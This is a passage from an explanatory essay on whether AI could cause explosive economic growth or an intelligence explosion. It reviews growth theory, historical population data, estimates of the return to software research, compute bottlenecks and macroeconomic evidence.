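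In a 2023 debate with Besiroglu in the magazine *Asterisk*, the economist Matt Clancy emphasized practical obstacles to explosive growth: experiments take time, regulators can delay new products, and adoption lags behind invention. Charles Jones cites self-driving cars as one example of how long such delays can last. More than 20 years have passed since a well-known desert race between robot cars in 2005.

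Delays of this kind are more likely to postpone an acceleration than to prevent one, and investment lags barely changed Erdil and Besiroglu's result. Researchers can also run more experiments at the same time, though with diminishing returns. Regulation could do more than delay an acceleration, because a lasting ban on automating an essential task would have the same effect as a task that machines could never learn.

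Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree with the optimists that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and that textbook growth theory allows double-digit growth. But they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and regard 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They advise thinking first about income levels rather than growth rates. Doubling income in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, while growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich over the same period.

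Double-digit growth, they argue, needs five assumptions to hold together:

- Automation spreads fast through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, rather than on human company or goods that need scarce materials.
- Somebody has the income to buy the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy the gains.
- AI automates research and makes technology itself grow explosively.

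The second assumption applies Baumol's point to consumer spending. However cheap machine-made goods become, they cannot drive total growth if people shift their spending to other things. The fifth assumption can be challenged, because Erdil and Besiroglu describe how cheap AI workers could raise growth to 30 percent a year without any new ideas.

Moll and Imas have also bet that real GDP per person in the United States will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They would win the bet even if growth reached 14 percent, even though that would show that their baseline was wrong.

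### A rival theory of growth

The case for a singularity also assumes that semi-endogenous theory is right about research. Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* examines the theory's main competitor. In second-wave models, a constant number of researchers working on a product can improve it at a constant percentage rate forever. A larger population brings more kinds of products, so each product still gets the same research effort, and growth does not speed up. This explains why growth has not sped up as the number of researchers has risen, without assuming that ideas get harder to find.

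The product-level studies by Bloom and colleagues are not conclusive, because when a product becomes too hard to improve, entrepreneurs may replace it with a new one that has more room for improvement.

Trammell found that nearly all of these models have a strange implication that a country could produce infinite real GDP in almost no time by quickly narrowing its range of products and concentrating its researchers on the few that remained. The exception is a 1998 model by Alwyn Young, in which extra researchers on the same product soon add very little. Trammell considers the extreme case, in which no research team, however large, can improve a product faster than some maximum rate.

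Full automation then still makes growth accelerate, but without a singularity, which Aghion and colleagues call a Type I explosion. If robots that build more robots initially multiply by 20 percent a year and technology can improve by at most 2 percent a year, the robots' growth rate takes about 35 years to double to 40 percent. An economy on this path could easily pass Davidson's 30 percent threshold, so the model is a much stronger argument against infinite output than against very fast growth.

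Trammell also considers a second possibility, in which past growth really was that wasteful because inventors kept creating slightly different products to secure their own patents. AI researchers that coordinated better could then bring extremely fast growth even if they were no more numerous or clever than people. Trammell finds this much less plausible. He thinks ideas getting harder to find explains most, but not all, of the long fall in research productivity.

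### Three scenarios to 2030

Korinek and Charles Jones, who both now work at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, combine several of these positions in one model. It divides workers into cognitive occupations, which AI affects directly, and all others. Users choose how many tasks AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much it saves on each task, and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5 and attach no probabilities to their three scenarios. The task shares and unemployment rates in the table come from Axios's *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

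| Scenario | Share of tasks AI performs by 2030 | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | +1.6% | little changed |
| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | nearly a third | +32% | nearly 12% |

In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent a year and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher because those occupations have become the weak links. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults, and their median answers produce results close to the substantial scenario when entered into the model.

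Very little of the extra growth comes from new ideas. Even in the extreme scenario, the larger economy spends only about a third more on research by 2030. With a return to research of 0.35, that would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10 percent, but most of the gain takes decades, and the stock is only 0.6 percent higher by 2030. The 15 percent growth comes almost entirely from AI doing cognitive work and from the capital this attracts.

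Korinek and colleagues regard the research effect as a likely lower bound, since the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation and cannot produce a singularity. The model takes the pace of AI progress as one of its inputs. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes the extreme scenario as probably driven by AI systems that improve themselves, so the model accounts for self-improvement through that assumed pace rather than through the equation for research. The model also leaves out rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030.

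## What the evidence says where the two sides part

Researchers have looked to ancient population figures, chess engines, AI companies' spending and national statistics for evidence about explosive growth. Most of these data were collected for other purposes, and several of the best-known estimates depend on one or two weak numbers.

### Has growth been hyperbolic before?

Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) gives the classic argument that population growth and technological progress have reinforced each other. For most of history, people lived near subsistence, so a better plough led to more people instead of richer ones, and more people came up with more ideas.

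In Kremer's simplest model, output is A·L^(1−θ), where A is technology, L is the population and θ is land's share of output. Income per person is therefore A·L^(−θ). If it stays at subsistence, population is proportional to A^(1/θ). The model adds Romer's research equation, in which technology grows at the rate δ·L, so population grows at the rate δ·L/θ. Because this rate is proportional to the population, growth is hyperbolic.

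Kremer tested this in two ways. Using estimates of world population over the past million years, he found that its growth rate rose roughly in proportion to its size until recent times. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa, together the largest region, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island, the inhabitants had died out. The theory predicts this ranking, but there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals.

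Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a hyperbolic model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The model includes random shocks, such as plagues, whose effects carry forward. In the best fit, a doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half, and output becomes infinite around 2047, give or take 16 years. That range assumes that the model is correct, and Roodman regards infinite output as impossible. The model also fits the last two centuries poorly. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 exceeded at least 90 percent of the model's predictions when he fitted it only to data from before each of those years, but growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts.

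The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2000 that economic growth came in separate modes (hunting, farming and industry), each with its own steady rate. The economy's doubling time fell from hundreds of thousands of years under hunting to about a thousand years under farming, and to a decade or two under industry.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) wrote that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Archaeological data did not clearly show a hyperbola, and Garfinkel concluded that a single jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the record at least as well as a hyperbola does.

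He also found that Kremer's model may not predict hyperbolic growth if its parameters come from more recent data. In the equations above, if ideas get harder to find and λ = 1, the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(1/θ − β). With a land share of one third, the exponent is 3 − β. The usual estimate of β for the modern American economy is about 3, so small changes in the land share or β determine whether growth accelerates.

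The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures before 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration, since a 50 percent error in the population estimate for the year 1 would erase it. But he argued that growth accelerated continuously after 1500, which doesn't fit well with a series of modes that each have a constant growth rate. In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes. He adds that this would not rule out another explosion, because Hanson extrapolated from the earlier jumps to a next mode in which the economy doubles within days or weeks, though there were only two jumps to extrapolate from.

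Kremer's loop has since broken, whatever the shape of the early curve. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and jokingly predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved, because people had fewer children as they grew richer. AI could close the loop again by turning output into researchers. The historical record makes such a loop plausible, but the data are too poor to predict when a singularity would occur.

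### Is the return to software research above 1?

For software alone, progress accelerates if r is above 1. When growth is steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Software is more efficient when it needs less computing power for the same performance.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied the chess engine Stockfish, whose developers have tested each version since 2013. They converted gains in playing strength into savings of computing power and estimated r at about 0.83, too low for an explosion. Chess has unusually good data, but research input is hard to count even there, because Stockfish's playing strength jumped in 2020 when it adopted neural networks, a technique that owes much to work outside chess. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software, the data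 are scarcer and the estimates of r have very wide ranges.

The same methods cast doubt on the figure of about a third for the whole economy. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the American data of Bloom and colleagues and got a similar r of about 0.25. But the number of researchers and TFP had risen so closely together that 67 years of data provided only as much information for separating λ from β as about three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not reject a λ of zero, which would mean that adding researchers has no effect. Anyone who trusts the estimate of r therefore needs other reasons to believe that research drives growth.

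In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared how fast software improved in several areas of computing with how fast the number of researchers grew. They found that software had probably improved faster, which implies an r above 1.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured research input by the number of published papers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress.

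Ho and Whitfill stress that their data are weak. Their count of language papers leaves out ideas from other fields, such as a technique from computer vision that modern language models rely on. They had only an average growth rate for software quality, not a yearly series. They also tried measuring research input at OpenAI, where computing power had grown about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency tripled each year. With compute making up two thirds of research spending, these figures give an r just under 1. Including academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, would raise the estimate.

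All these figures are based on the assumption that research inputs grow in the same mix as before. In a software explosion, the number of AI researchers rises but the number of chips available for experiments does not. If researchers and chips can partly replace each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, Ho and Whitfill multiply r by the researchers' share of spending, about a third. This reduces an r of 1.2 to 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, which is too low for an explosion.

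### Can better researchers make up for scarce chips?

The correction would be smaller the more easily researchers could replace chips. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this by examining how AI companies changed their mix of staff and computing power as the relative prices changed. In one version of the analysis, they found that researchers and chips are substitutes. But when they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, they found that each is nearly useless without the other.

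Which version is right depends on whether small experiments predict what will work at full scale. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models, and AI may learn to do so better. In *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, Favaro and Clark (2026) compared Claude models with human researchers on AI research decisions. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the Claude models released in 2025. Better decisions could yield more research from a fixed supply of chips, but this result does not show whether the largest models will need ever larger experiments.

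*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) addresses a different bottleneck, the research tasks that AI cannot yet do. Tadepalli distinguishes AI's efficiency on tasks it can already perform from its capability, the share of tasks it can perform. Both have to improve fast enough, because gains in efficiency alone leave research limited by the tasks humans must still do, while gains in capability alone spread the same chips over more tasks.

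Tadepalli used published estimates for efficiency. For capability, he used measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, of the longest tasks that models complete half the time. The length of those tasks, measured by the time a skilled person would need, has doubled every four to seven months. He estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent range 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49 percent of his simulations. That share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest, and published estimates of that progress differ by a factor of ten. The model also leaves out shortages of chips for experiments and training, so the 49 percent does not account for the problem that Whitfill and Wu studied.

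A return above 1 also doesn't guarantee a singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the usual models produce one partly because progress in them depends on a power of A. If dA/dt is instead proportional to A·log(A), growth eventually outpaces every exponential, but A stays finite at every date. Ord argues that a loop can reach infinity only if the time needed to produce each new generation of AI shrinks towards zero. Training runs can currently take three months or more.

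### Is AI already speeding itself up enough?

AI is doing a rapidly growing share of AI research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. These figures measure how widely the company uses AI, but not whether each improvement in AI leads to a larger one.

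Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attempted that calculation. They measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. On this scale Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. In their model, progress keeps accelerating with no increase in chips or staff if

(return to research) × (rise in research productivity per index point) × (index points gained from better algorithms) > 1

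They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They set the last term at 6.5, the number of points the index rises when the computing power used for training grows by a factor of about 2.7. They assume better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power. The middle term must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more index point must make AI research at least about 15 percent more productive.

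They estimated the actual figure by comparing two dates. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, studies had not clearly shown any gain in engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points by then, so productivity rose about 9 percent per point. To reach the threshold, it would have needed to rise roughly tenfold over the same period.

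Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Engineers' work is also only part of research, so total research productivity rose by less. However, the 9 percent figure is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, and they expect the current value to be higher than it was at the start.

The threshold is just as uncertain. One estimate they list, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, is that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would double the return to research and lower the threshold from 15 percent to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent they estimate for the actual effect. But research inputs may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The comparison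 of 9 with 15 percent is therefore weak evidence that the loop was not yet sustaining itself, and we can infer little from it about models released since.

Even a self-sustaining loop might at first improve only a narrow set of abilities. Algorithms, mathematical proofs and much of programming are easy to test, whereas many other kinds of work offer slower and less reliable feedback. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI could get much better at improving AI without the economy accelerating to match.

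### Does it show in the economy?

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus proposed a way to use national statistics to look for an approaching singularity. If computers and other capital were replacing labour fast enough, productivity growth should speed up, capital should grow faster than output, capital's share of income should rise, and information technology should make up a growing part of the capital stock.

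Most of William Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity came out negative for the United States. Capital's share of income and the weight of information technology were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that a singularity would be about a century away.

Capital's share of income is the most useful of these signals because it roughly corresponds to α in the condition for explosive growth. But a rising share is not proof, since it can also result from firms gaining market power. Jones found that computers' share of business income has fallen since 2000, whereas a singularity would require it to rise.

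Investment is now a stronger signal than it was when Nordhaus wrote. Chan and colleagues note that the leading AI companies are investing more, relative to American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. But investors can be wrong, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that outside funding, not revenue, covers most of the companies' spending.

AI has had much less visible effect on productivity. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year. These figures leave out some benefits. When Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much they would accept to give up AI chatbots, the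 answers implied benefits well above the AI companies' revenues.

Weak productivity figures are evidence against an explosion already being under way, but they are poor evidence about later decades. Suppose an economy's growth rate starts at 2 percent a year and rises in proportion to output. In this model, output becomes infinite after 50 years, but growth takes 25 years to reach 4 percent.
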